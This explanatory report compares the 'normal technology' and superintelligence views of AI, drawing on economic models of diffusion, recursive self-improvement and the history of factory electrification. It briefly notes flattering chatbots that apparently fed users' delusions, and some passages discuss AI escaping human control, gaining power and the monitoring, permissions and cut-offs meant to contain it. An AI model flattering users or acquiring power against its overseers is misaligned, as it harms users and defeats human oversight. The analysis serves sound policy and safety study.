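# Governing Advanced AI as a General-Purpose Technology Rather Than Toward Superintelligence

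## What the two views of AI say

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data how to perform a task, whereas an ordinary program follows steps that a person wrote. A few companies now sell AI systems that write text and code, answer questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Governments have to decide which uses of these systems to regulate, what research to fund and whether to limit how powerful the systems may become. Their decisions depend heavily on what they expect the technology to turn into.

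Most of the debate is between two views. In the normal-technology view, AI is a tool comparable to electricity or the internet. It may remake most of the economy, but over decades, and ordinary institutions can control it. In the superintelligence view, AI may soon surpass people at nearly every kind of thinking and escape their control, so governments must base policy on that possibility.

### Terms

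A general-purpose technology, as the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined it in the 1990s, has three features. Most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further invention in the sectors that adopt it, as electric motors did once manufacturers redesigned their factories around them. Steam engines, computers and the internet are other standard examples. *AI and the Economy* (2026) adds AI to the list and notes that the economists' abbreviation, GPT, is unrelated to the "generative pre-trained transformers" behind many chatbots. To show that AI has the third feature, the paper lists fields where AI enables new work, such as medicine and finance, which is weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

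*Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about language models, did not accept the label. It applied a stricter test from the economists Lipsey and Carlaw, which requires, among other things, a single recognisable technology with many spillovers into other fields. It found that language models were a loose family of systems rather than a single technology, and that it was too early to tell how many spillovers they would have. Time may settle the question of spillovers. The other objection depends on where one draws the boundary of a technology, and one could raise it against "computers" too. In any case, the label decides little about policy, because someone who expects superintelligence can accept that AI has all three of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's features and still argue that it differs from the steam engine in being able to design its successor.

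Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people at most cognitive work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists eight competing definitions. Language models drafted most of the report's prose, and humans checked it. The report defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building AGI, defines it as a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable humans. A system that did most office work superbly, but only under constant human direction, could be AGI under RAND's definition but not Aguirre's. In policy exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants recommended very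 different measures depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

Superintelligence is a more distant prospect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Rafizadeh quotes in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains". The word has lately been used more loosely. According to Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that "super intelligence" should replace "artificial intelligence" as the name for the most advanced AI. Superintelligence in that sense already exists, but this doesn't show that machines can or will outthink everyone.

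Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Engineers measure the total for a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and Sarma and colleagues put its growth for leading models at roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Compute matters to governments because more of it has tended to produce more capable models, and because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so a state can realistically count, ration or supply it.

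### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named the normal-technology view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe present AI as a tool, and say that picturing it as a humanlike mind is neither accurate nor useful for understanding its effects on society. They predict that this will remain true for the foreseeable future and that transformative effects will arrive over decades. They say people can and should stay in control of AI, which they think requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They recommend that governments concentrate on resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks whatever their source.

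Many people accept the description but doubt the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor offer the prediction as a median outcome, without probabilities. They also leave military AI out of their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. The omission is understandable but large, because military advantage is one of the main reasons a government might race to develop AI.

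The prediction depends on distinguishing four stages that people usually group together as "AI progress". Invention is developing new methods that expand what AI can do. Innovation is making products from those methods. Adoption is a person, team or firm deciding to use a product. Diffusion is the broader social process through which use spreads, and for a disruptive technology it may require changes to norms, laws and the structure of firms.

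Narayanan's slides, which share the title *AI as Normal Technology* with the essay, follow one example through four stages. The invention is the large language model, a system that learns from huge quantities of text and can write code. Researchers track this stage with benchmarks, which are standard tests, and it can stall when a whole field pursues the same popular idea. The innovation is a code editor with a language model inside. The difficulty at this stage is turning a model that can do a task into a product that does it reliably, and progress can be measured with uplift studies, which compare how professionals work with and without the tool. Adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps for themselves. Surveys can count these people, but they need time to change their habits and learn what the tool gets wrong. For the last stage Narayanan writes only "extreme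 personalization", which presumably means that people expect software to fit them individually and that companies that sold the same program to millions have had to find another business. Economic indicators would register that change, which has to wait for organisations and laws to adjust.

Products also improve by being used, so a slow stage holds back the ones before it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours, with self-driving cars. The cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions, which yielded better data, which improved the software. This took more than two decades because every round happened on real roads, and safety limited how much each round could expand on the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most consequential uses of AI to resemble the cars.

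The title misled some readers, so Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) published a clarification in September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. It explains that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. Social effects depend on how people and a technology interact, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. Few observers foresaw the spread of AI companions, or the delusions that flattering chatbots seem to have fed in some users. In their judgement, the wave of AI election manipulation that many had forecast did not arrive. They also cite Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. His 2021 forecasts were very accurate about the technology but not about its social effects.

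The clarification also restates the thesis that a long causal chain runs from a gain in AI capability to an effect on society. Benefits and risks appear when AI is deployed, so people have many points at which to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this holds even if AI begins to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system, where better technical design cannot remove them. They call this a very weak claim and concede that many readers find it almost tautological. It is also hard to test, because it concerns what happens after a gain in capability, so no such gain, however fast, counts directly against it. The original essay made riskier predictions, for instance that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

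Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that humans can keep control of AI because they consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, an incoherent notion. They argue that different species do not line up on a single scale of intelligence, and that safety depends on power, the ability to change one's environment. Because humans have always gained power from tools, they think AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but argue that humans would lose control only if a capable system acquired power and then used it against human interests. They would use audits, monitoring, narrow permissions and automatic cut-offs to keep systems from acquiring that power. People who expect superintelligence, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe them, doubt that anyone can do this and rely instead on alignment, which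 means making systems act as their developers and users intend.

### The superintelligence view

That description fits some holders of the view better than others. Aguirre thinks many of the dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment. He argues that developers set a score for the system to improve and let training find the billions of numbers that raise it, so nobody writes down the method or can read it off the result. More compute makes such systems more capable, and companies plan to increase compute by orders of magnitude. AI already contributes to its own improvement, and once it equals human researchers at AI research, progress would probably accelerate out of control. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, each better AI is also better at the research that produces the next. Aguirre thinks the outcome would be a second intelligent species that people could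 neither understand nor predict, and therefore could not control.

Even Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute little in the opening steps of the argument. It depends mostly on the runaway and on the inference from "we cannot predict it" to "we cannot control it". Narayanan and Kapoor reject that inference because institutions already restrain many things they cannot predict. Aguirre also overstates how far experts agree with him. He writes that the vast majority no longer find it tenable that smarter-than-human AGI is decades away, but the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047 in the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues treat as the latest large one.

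Several people who build these systems hold a starker version of this view. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that his colleagues believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 per cent. The article criticises journalists for trusting such numbers because of who gave them. That criticism is fair, since a percentage alone shows what an insider believes but not why. It does not apply to Aguirre's argument, which readers can examine step by step.

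People who expect superintelligence propose incompatible policies in response. One is to forbid it, or at least slow its arrival. Aguirre wants governments to track compute and cap how much anyone may use to train or run a model, to impose strict liability on developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and to demand stronger safety guarantees as the risk rises. He wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead of AGI, meaning systems that may be very capable but lack that dangerous combination. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*, it would prohibit developing and deploying superintelligent systems, pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist, and create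 a new cabinet-level agency.

Others would build powerful AI and focus on controlling it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it, and he urged companies to put safety, alignment and security first and to depart from their "default path". He also questioned whether superintelligence is inevitable. The statistician Will Fithian, whom Common Dreams also quotes, pointed out that Wang neither committed Meta to slowing down or stopping nor called for government to make it do so. Fithian would halt the training of new frontier models immediately and negotiate with China to make the halt international.

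A third policy is to build superintelligence before a rival does. "Whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins," Trump told the General Assembly, as Sinha reports. He uses the term loosely, so this is better evidence of a policy of racing than of a belief in superhuman machines. A more careful argument for racing is that superintelligence could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no adversary could counter it, and that leaving that lead to China would be dangerous. This argument assumes that the winner can control what it has built and that the race leaves enough time to learn how. Aguirre rejects the first assumption because he thinks AGI would absorb power rather than give it to its owner. Anyone who supports racing and also believes the risk is real therefore needs the control policy to succeed sooner than it would have to without a race.

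### Capability and diffusion as separate questions

The stages that Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish can run at different speeds, so AI has no single pace. Sarma and colleagues separate how quickly capabilities improve once systems reach human level at key cognitive tasks from how quickly those capabilities change the economy. Each can be fast or slow, which gives four cases.

| | Slow diffusion | Fast diffusion |
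|---|---|---|
| Slow capability gain | Models improve step by step and firms take decades to reorganise around them. This is the usual picture of a normal technology. | Modest improvements reach most workplaces quickly and change the economy without any leap in capability. |
| Fast capability gain | AI research accelerates inside laboratories while most workplaces change little. | Systems far beyond human ability appear and spread within years. This is the usual picture of superintelligence. |

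AI capabilities can improve quickly even while adoption across the economy remains slow. In the code editor example, a laboratory can give its newest model to its own engineers on the day it works. Those engineers know its faults better than any customer would, and nobody has to rewrite a hospital's procedures or an insurer's contracts first. Most of the limits on adoption and diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply outside the laboratory. If the model helps to build a better one, the laboratory could repeat the process several times before an ordinary firm decides whether to buy the first version.

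This might not happen that fast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of AI research to rise gradually, and they mention limits that also apply inside laboratories, including hardware, cost and knowledge that can only come from experiments in the outside world. Sarma and colleagues describe a view that true superintelligence could come a decade or more after AI fully automates AI research. The case may also be unstable, because very capable systems might help with their own deployment, which would make slow diffusion fast.

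If AI advanced quickly in the laboratory but changed the economy slowly, "normal technology" would describe only the economy, and "superintelligence is arriving" would describe only the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that their argument for slow economic impact holds however quickly AI methods improve. Their reassurance about risk also depends on danger coming mainly from deployment. But a laboratory that uses a powerful system for its own research has in a sense deployed it, with no customer or outside inspector there to notice when it misbehaves.

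Evidence would also be scarce. Adoption surveys and productivity statistics could stay flat throughout the acceleration. Companies own the records that would reveal it, such as laboratories' internal productivity figures and logs of code changes, and Sarma and colleagues note that researchers there have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution in what they choose to report. Even a steep rise in the share of research that AI performs would be ambiguous, since laboratories might need the extra automation just to keep up their present pace.

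## Economic models of diffusion and of self-improving research

Economists have one family of models for how a technology spreads through firms and another for how better AI might speed up AI research, so supporters of either view of AI can cite respectable theory. Diffusion models take the technology roughly as it is and estimate how much output it adds once firms have learned to use it. Their estimates for the coming decade range from almost no added output to a strong boom. Models of research feedback describe how fast the technology itself improves, and small changes in a few poorly measured numbers can shift their results from slowing progress to explosive progress.

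### Why the statistics may lag

A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology usually has to redesign its procedures, retrain its staff and develop new products. This work costs money immediately, but national accounts mostly omit the know-how it creates. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models the effect on productivity figures. In the early years, statisticians count all the firm's inputs but miss part of its output, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later, the know-how helps to produce ordinary goods, which statisticians do count, so measured growth is too high. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

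Suppose a firm of 100 people moves ten of them from serving customers to rebuilding its procedures around AI. Sales fall by a tenth while the headcount stays the same, so productivity seems to have dropped by a tenth, although the ten are producing something valuable. If the new procedures later let the 100 people serve a fifth more customers than they did originally, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point.

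The effect was large for computers. After adjusting US data for this hidden investment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, was 15.9 per cent above the official level at the end of 2017. In their 2018 working paper, the gap was 11.3 per cent for the end of 2004, so it was still widening decades after firms began buying computers. In the same paper, they also found a small but growing effect from hidden investment in AI.

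Brynjolfsson thinks the United States may now be on the upward part of the curve. He told Fortune (2026) that productivity rose by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, against an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade, and that the country was moving into a "harvest phase". He added that several more periods of growth would be needed to confirm the trend. His model also implies that official figures overstate productivity growth during a harvest. Because the J-curve can explain both flat productivity (firms are investing) and rising productivity (the investment is paying off), economists need a separate measure of the hidden investment to test it.

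### How large the gain could be

The J-curve concerns timing, and a separate calculation gives the size of the gain. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that he first circulated in 2024, used a version of a result called Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If tasks that account for 5 per cent of an economy's costs become 10 per cent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for 0.5 per cent less. Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect about 4.6 per cent of tasks within ten years and save about 14.4 per cent on each. Multiplying these gives a saving of 0.66 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. He took both inputs from the studies available at the time, so the result is now more useful as a starting point than as a forecast. The same formula can also produce large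 estimates. If AI affected 40 per cent of tasks and saved 30 per cent on each, the total saving would be 12 per cent.

Later researchers who used Acemoglu's framework mostly estimated larger gains. Three OECD economists extended his method and put the gain at 0.3 to 0.9 points a year, according to the abstract quoted by the Japanese blog himaginary (2025). *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing the methods, gives Anthropic's estimate as 0.7 to 1.8 points. Anthropic based this estimate on records of how people use its chatbot, Claude. It could easily be too high, because people tend to bring a chatbot the tasks it is good at, and a task done faster in the chat may take extra time to check afterwards.

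Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines the task framework with an adoption timeline drawn from comparable technologies. A table in Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), published by an investment firm, lists the result as a gain of 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 3 per cent by 2055. The economist Jonathan Haskel bases his estimate instead on investment in software, data and other intangible assets. In a talk abstract published by MS2Discovery, he expects AI to add as much as 1 percentage point a year to growth in output per worker in the United States but only about 0.3 in Europe.

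Even at 1.8 percentage points a year, the top of this range, the gain is about 20 per cent over a decade. That would more than double recent American productivity growth but still be compatible with the normal-technology view. Most of these estimates, however, concern savings on work that people already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu sets aside the most important channel, AI's effect on research and development, and argues that even a mild shift towards computing-heavy research could double productivity growth. The objection is sound, because faster research can raise output every year, while making a task cheaper raises it only once. But it doesn't show that the effect would be large, because research has slow steps of its own.

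### The slowest task

Tasks are complements when each is useless without the others. Suppose an office produces reports that each need an hour of drafting and an hour of checking. If AI makes drafting ten times faster, each report takes 66 minutes instead of 120, and the office can produce about 1.8 times as many. Even faster drafting cannot double the original output, because each report still needs an hour of checking.

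Changes in relative prices strengthen the effect. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that once people automate a task, its cost and value tend to fall relative to human labour. Spending therefore shifts towards tasks that machines still do badly, and even large gains in one automated task add less and less to total output.

The same arithmetic can support the other view. If AI later makes checking ten times faster too, the report takes 12 minutes. The first improvement raised output to 1.8 times its original level, and the second raises it to 10 times. An economy full of complementary tasks could look normal for a long time and then change quickly once AI sped up the last slow tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, because they expect people to keep moving to tasks that nobody has automated, including some that do not exist yet. Their prediction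 is reasonable given the past two centuries, although in that time no machine could take up new tasks as readily as a person could.

### When research feeds on itself

AI research might be the first field to overcome its slow tasks, through recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this loop is not automatic, since a system can improve at general tasks without helping with the ones that hold research back. It adds that even if the loop exists, this does not imply any particular rate of growth.

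A simple model supplies the rate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adapt one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. They track algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same level of capability. On one measure it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. With A for the quality of the software in this sense and S for research effort:

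growth rate of A = constant × S^l × A^(−b)

The exponent l measures how much extra research effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent b measures how much harder further improvements become once people have found the easy ones. With a fixed number of human researchers, S is constant and growth slows as A rises. Economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research.

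Now suppose that AI does the research. If doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, S rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(l−b). Growth therefore speeds up if l is larger than b and slows down if it is smaller. The table assumes that software efficiency initially triples each year.

| l − b | Growth rate after a tenfold rise in A | Time for a thousandfold rise in A |
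|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.26 times as fast | 4.5 years |
| 0 | Unchanged | 6.3 years |
| −0.1 | 0.79 times as fast | 9.1 years |

In the top row, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time. In the top row, the formula makes A infinite after about nine years. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the assumptions would have to fail before then, but the model cannot be used to predict how far AI would have advanced by that point. In the bottom row, progress slows even though AI does all the research. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence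 explosion, but in this model the explosion also requires l to exceed b.

Growth looks similar on both sides of the threshold at first. After a tenfold rise in A, which takes about two years in either case, the growth rates differ by a factor of only 1.6, and estimates of software progress are much less precise than that. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which studies a similar model, concludes that research can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplification. In the formula above, for example, a larger constant speeds up growth in every row of the table without changing l − b. Inspecting one company at a time could also mislead, because the same paper finds that improvements shared between organisations can make the whole field self-amplifying when no single organisation is.

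### Fixed compute and slow experiments

The weakest assumption in the fast case is that research effort rises in step with improvements in the software. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only a tenth of the computing OpenAI used for research and development went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. If software improves while the stock of chips stays the same, a growing number of automated researchers must share the same chips.

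The model can also include a limit on computing power for experiments. If research effort depends half on the software and half on a fixed stock of chips, S rises only with the square root of A, and the growth rate changes as A^(l/2−b). With l at 0.6 and b at 0.5, growth that would have accelerated without the chip constraint now slows, and after a tenfold rise in A it is about 0.63 times as fast. If experiments and ideas are strict complements, S eventually stops rising and the loop adds nothing more. But clever researchers might learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one attempt they know of to estimate how well labour can replace experimental compute in AI research was inconclusive.

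Training compute may be a limit too. Forecasters usually treat software quality and training compute as interchangeable, so that doubling either has the same effect on capability. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements helped mainly in very large training runs. In their extreme case, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is software quality and T is training compute. If T stops growing, raising A above T does not increase capability. They also suggest that the evidence may imply a weaker limit, because developers may have found ideas that suit huge training runs because they knew such runs were coming. With fixed compute, they might have looked for different ideas.

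A loop can also speed up progress for a while and then stop. AI might quickly improve one part of model training but not another, and if training needs both, the second part will come to account for most of the cost, as checking did in the office. Some parts also have limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, no researcher, human or AI, can more than double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and people inside a laboratory might find its first months hard to distinguish from the start of a more sustained acceleration.

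Outside computing, better ideas cannot always shorten the time experiments take. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, uses a simulation to show this in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). An artificial researcher tests one hypothesis after another. More intelligence makes it more likely to choose the most useful test available, but each test takes as long as before. The "superintelligent" researcher makes the best choice 90 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 10 per cent, and otherwise each picks at random. When nearly all the hypotheses are useless, the superintelligent researcher is at most nine times as fast. When half are useful, the formula makes it only about 1.7 times as fast, because random picks are useful half the time.

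Luuk then made each test take 100 times as long to represent physical experiments. Even a researcher that always chose correctly needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital version. Requiring permission for certain steps also helped contain the stronger system, cutting its advantage over the ordinary researcher from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold in the digital version.

The simulation makes the logic clear but cannot show how large the limit is in practice, because the ceiling of nine follows directly from the choice of 90 and 10 per cent. Luuk's researcher also cannot invent a quicker test, run a thousand tests at once or replace a test with a calculation, all of which good scientists do. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument for fields such as medicine and economic policy, where new knowledge may require experiments on people. A society can refuse to speed up those experiments,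 and Narayanan and Kapoor think it should.

Luuk himself treats purely digital work as the main exception, and most AI research is digital. Slow experiments therefore offer more protection against AI that quickly designs new drugs or materials than against AI that writes better AI. Chip factories are physical, so the limit applies again once the software needs more hardware than exists.

### How strong the loop is now

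Cunningham and colleagues have made what seems to be the most careful public attempt to determine whether the present system is above or below the threshold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from the results of many tests. Estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so they assume that research effort has so far translated one for one into better software, which means that l equals b in the terms used above. On Epoch's data, a threefold rise in efficiency is worth about seven points on the index. The loop would therefore sustain itself if seven more points tripled research effort, which they calculate as an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

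Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity has actually risen by about 9 per cent for each point that models have gained. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is roughly 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, making software three times as efficient would not double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is not currently strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but that it appears to be strengthening and they cannot rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

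They call the calculation rough, and its inputs could be wrong in either direction. Engineers probably exaggerate how much AI helps them. Engineering is only part of research, so even a true fourfold gain in engineering would mean a smaller gain in research overall. Both points suggest the loop is weaker than 9 per cent implies.

The average may also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, it would have grown by about 19 per cent with each of those last four points, above the threshold. No published data show whether this happened.

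The threshold also depends on how fast software has been improving. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training in small models, to tenfold, for the whole process. With the tenfold figure and nothing else changed, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the same survey answers would put the industry above it. But research inputs may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is good evidence that the loop is neither negligible nor obviously explosive, but weaker evidence about whether the industry is above or below the threshold.

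A self-sustaining acceleration could bring fast progress in the laboratory while diffusion to the wider economy remains slow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce economic value. Only the narrow ones appear in the condition for accelerating software. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, concentrated in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers.

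Over a longer period, diffusion and self-improving research are linked through revenue. More capable AI brings in revenue, which laboratories spend on chips and data to develop still more capable AI. If customers adopt slowly, or if local opposition blocks new data centres, laboratories have less to spend on the compute their research needs. For now, investors cover most of the laboratories' spending, so slow sales hold back research only to the extent that they worry investors.

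### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the superintelligence view even if the self-improvement loop proved strong. They consider the notion of superintelligence incoherent because there is no single scale of intelligence, and they argue that what matters is power. They point out that modern people can alter the planet's climate with much the same brains as their distant ancestors, so the extra power must come from knowledge and tools. If AI is another such tool, then AI alone should be compared with a person who uses AI, and they think there are few tasks where that person would fall far behind.

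Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a human paired with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. They attribute this to speed, which they think is irrelevant in most real work. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools and keep control of the overall system. They believe that in fields such as election forecasting, trained people already perform nearly as well as the randomness of events allows.

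There is no single scale of intelligence, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not need one. An athlete who beats a rival in all ten events of a decathlon is better however one weighs the events. Similarly, a system that far outperformed people in virtually every domain would count as superintelligent without any formula for combining the domains. The idea is coherent even if one doubts that such a system is possible.

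The comparison with people who use AI also works only while the people contribute something. If research or negotiation became like chess, people would add only a slower approval step. Narayanan and Kapoor say that when humans must approve every decision, the approval usually becomes a rubber stamp or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. The audits and limited permissions they prefer may well work better, but their case against superintelligence then rests on a prediction that few important tasks will become like chess. That gives reasons to think superintelligence is unlikely, but it doesn't show that the concept is incoherent.

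This criticism does not undermine their emphasis on power. Luuk reaches a similar position by separating intelligence, knowledge and control, and he defines control as the set of actions a system can carry out. A brilliant system has almost no effect if it cannot act or communicate, and even a stupid one can do great harm if it has authority over something important. But Luuk still treats superintelligence as a meaningful threshold, and he describes how it could quickly become dangerous. Where everything decisive is digital, a capable system might gain both knowledge and control without waiting for any physical experiment. Whether people can deny access to a system that is good at obtaining it is a practical question that redefining intelligence does not answer.

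The argument about power also does not affect the self-improvement model, which does not use the word "intelligence." The loop needs only software that does useful research on software, so someone who dropped the concept of superintelligence would still have to ask whether l is greater than b.

### The assumptions that matter

The disagreement is mainly about whether AI can substitute for the things it fails to speed up, such as checking, reorganisation, experiments and chips. In the slow case it cannot, so these set the pace. In the fast case, enough good software can work around them, or AI eventually speeds them up too. Acemoglu's calculation also holds AI's abilities close to what earlier studies measured, while the self-improvement model lets them grow without limit unless b or a shortage of compute limits them. Both treatments are assumptions rather than findings about AI. A fast loop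 would lead to the dangers that worry people who expect superintelligence only if skill at improving algorithms also carried over to other kinds of work and people failed to limit what the resulting systems could do.

Laboratories could settle part of this with data that Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish: how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The best way to test substitution between labour and compute would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

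## How earlier general-purpose technologies spread and were regulated

Economic models explain why a new technology takes time to raise output, but not how long it takes. People usually estimate the delay from historical cases, most often the electric motor.

### Electricity in American factories

The economic historian Paul David made the electric motor the standard example of slow diffusion. According to David (1990), electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories around 1900 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. He was writing about computers, and pointed out that an observer in 1900 was as far in time from Edison's first generating stations as David was in 1990 from the first memory chips and microprocessors.

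The engineering explains much of the delay. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes factories before electric motors. One steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts and belts ran all day, however few machines were in use, and when a shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or even the whole factory.

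Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. Initially, they replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Switching to a motor suited small workshops, because small steam engines wasted fuel, and mills that could bring in power from a distant river. Large steam-powered factories gained little, and steam usually remained cheaper for them.

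In the 1890s some firms began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. They could then switch off idle groups, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a finished product, so this saved less than 1 per cent of total costs.

The large gain came from giving every machine its own motor, known as unit drive. This usually cost more to install, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, and total motor capacity was often five to seven times as large. But without the shafts, manufacturers could place machines in the order the work passed through them, run cranes anywhere in the building and move one machine without stopping the others. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses on the same floor. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers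 whose output had often risen by 20 to 30 per cent with the same space, machines and workers. Firms with disappointing results were probably less keen to report them, but even a fifth of that gain would have been worth more than the entire saving on fuel.

Most firms waited until the 1920s mainly because their old plants still worked and scrapping them did not pay, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that kept its motor-driven line shafts until 1962. Power prices also fell substantially only after 1914 to 1917, when large regional stations overtook factories' own generators, and this depended on political changes that freed utilities from regulation by individual towns. In the investment boom of the 1920s, firms built new single-storey factories around unit drive. Electricity's share of factory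 power rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1 per cent a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause. David and Wright attribute the acceleration partly to electrification and partly to changes in the labour market. War and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer. Electrification and these employment practices reinforced each other, since electrified plants were easy to disrupt and benefited from reliable staff.

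Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, cite David's finding that nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central station and visible gains in productivity. They explain that the gains had to wait for a new kind of factory, and the history supports this explanation better than it supports the number. Part of the delay came about because old factory buildings were still usable and the power grid had yet to be built. AI mostly reaches firms through computers and networks they already have, so the hard part for them is redesigning the work. Nobody has worked out how much of the 40-year delay came from that kind of redesign.

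Computers have since provided a partial test of the analogy. In 1999 David and Wright saw signs of faster growth, and American productivity did grow faster from the mid-1990s, but it slowed again after about a decade. By their account, electricity had helped start a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. Both technologies raised productivity growth only after a lag, but the gains differed greatly in size and length.

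### Inventing a technology and spreading it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country overtakes its rivals by using a general-purpose technology across more of its economy. Wide use raises productivity in many industries for decades, whereas a monopoly on an invention enriches one industry until competitors catch up. Ding therefore thinks historians of the great powers have often asked the wrong question, which is what country invented and dominated the new industries of its day.

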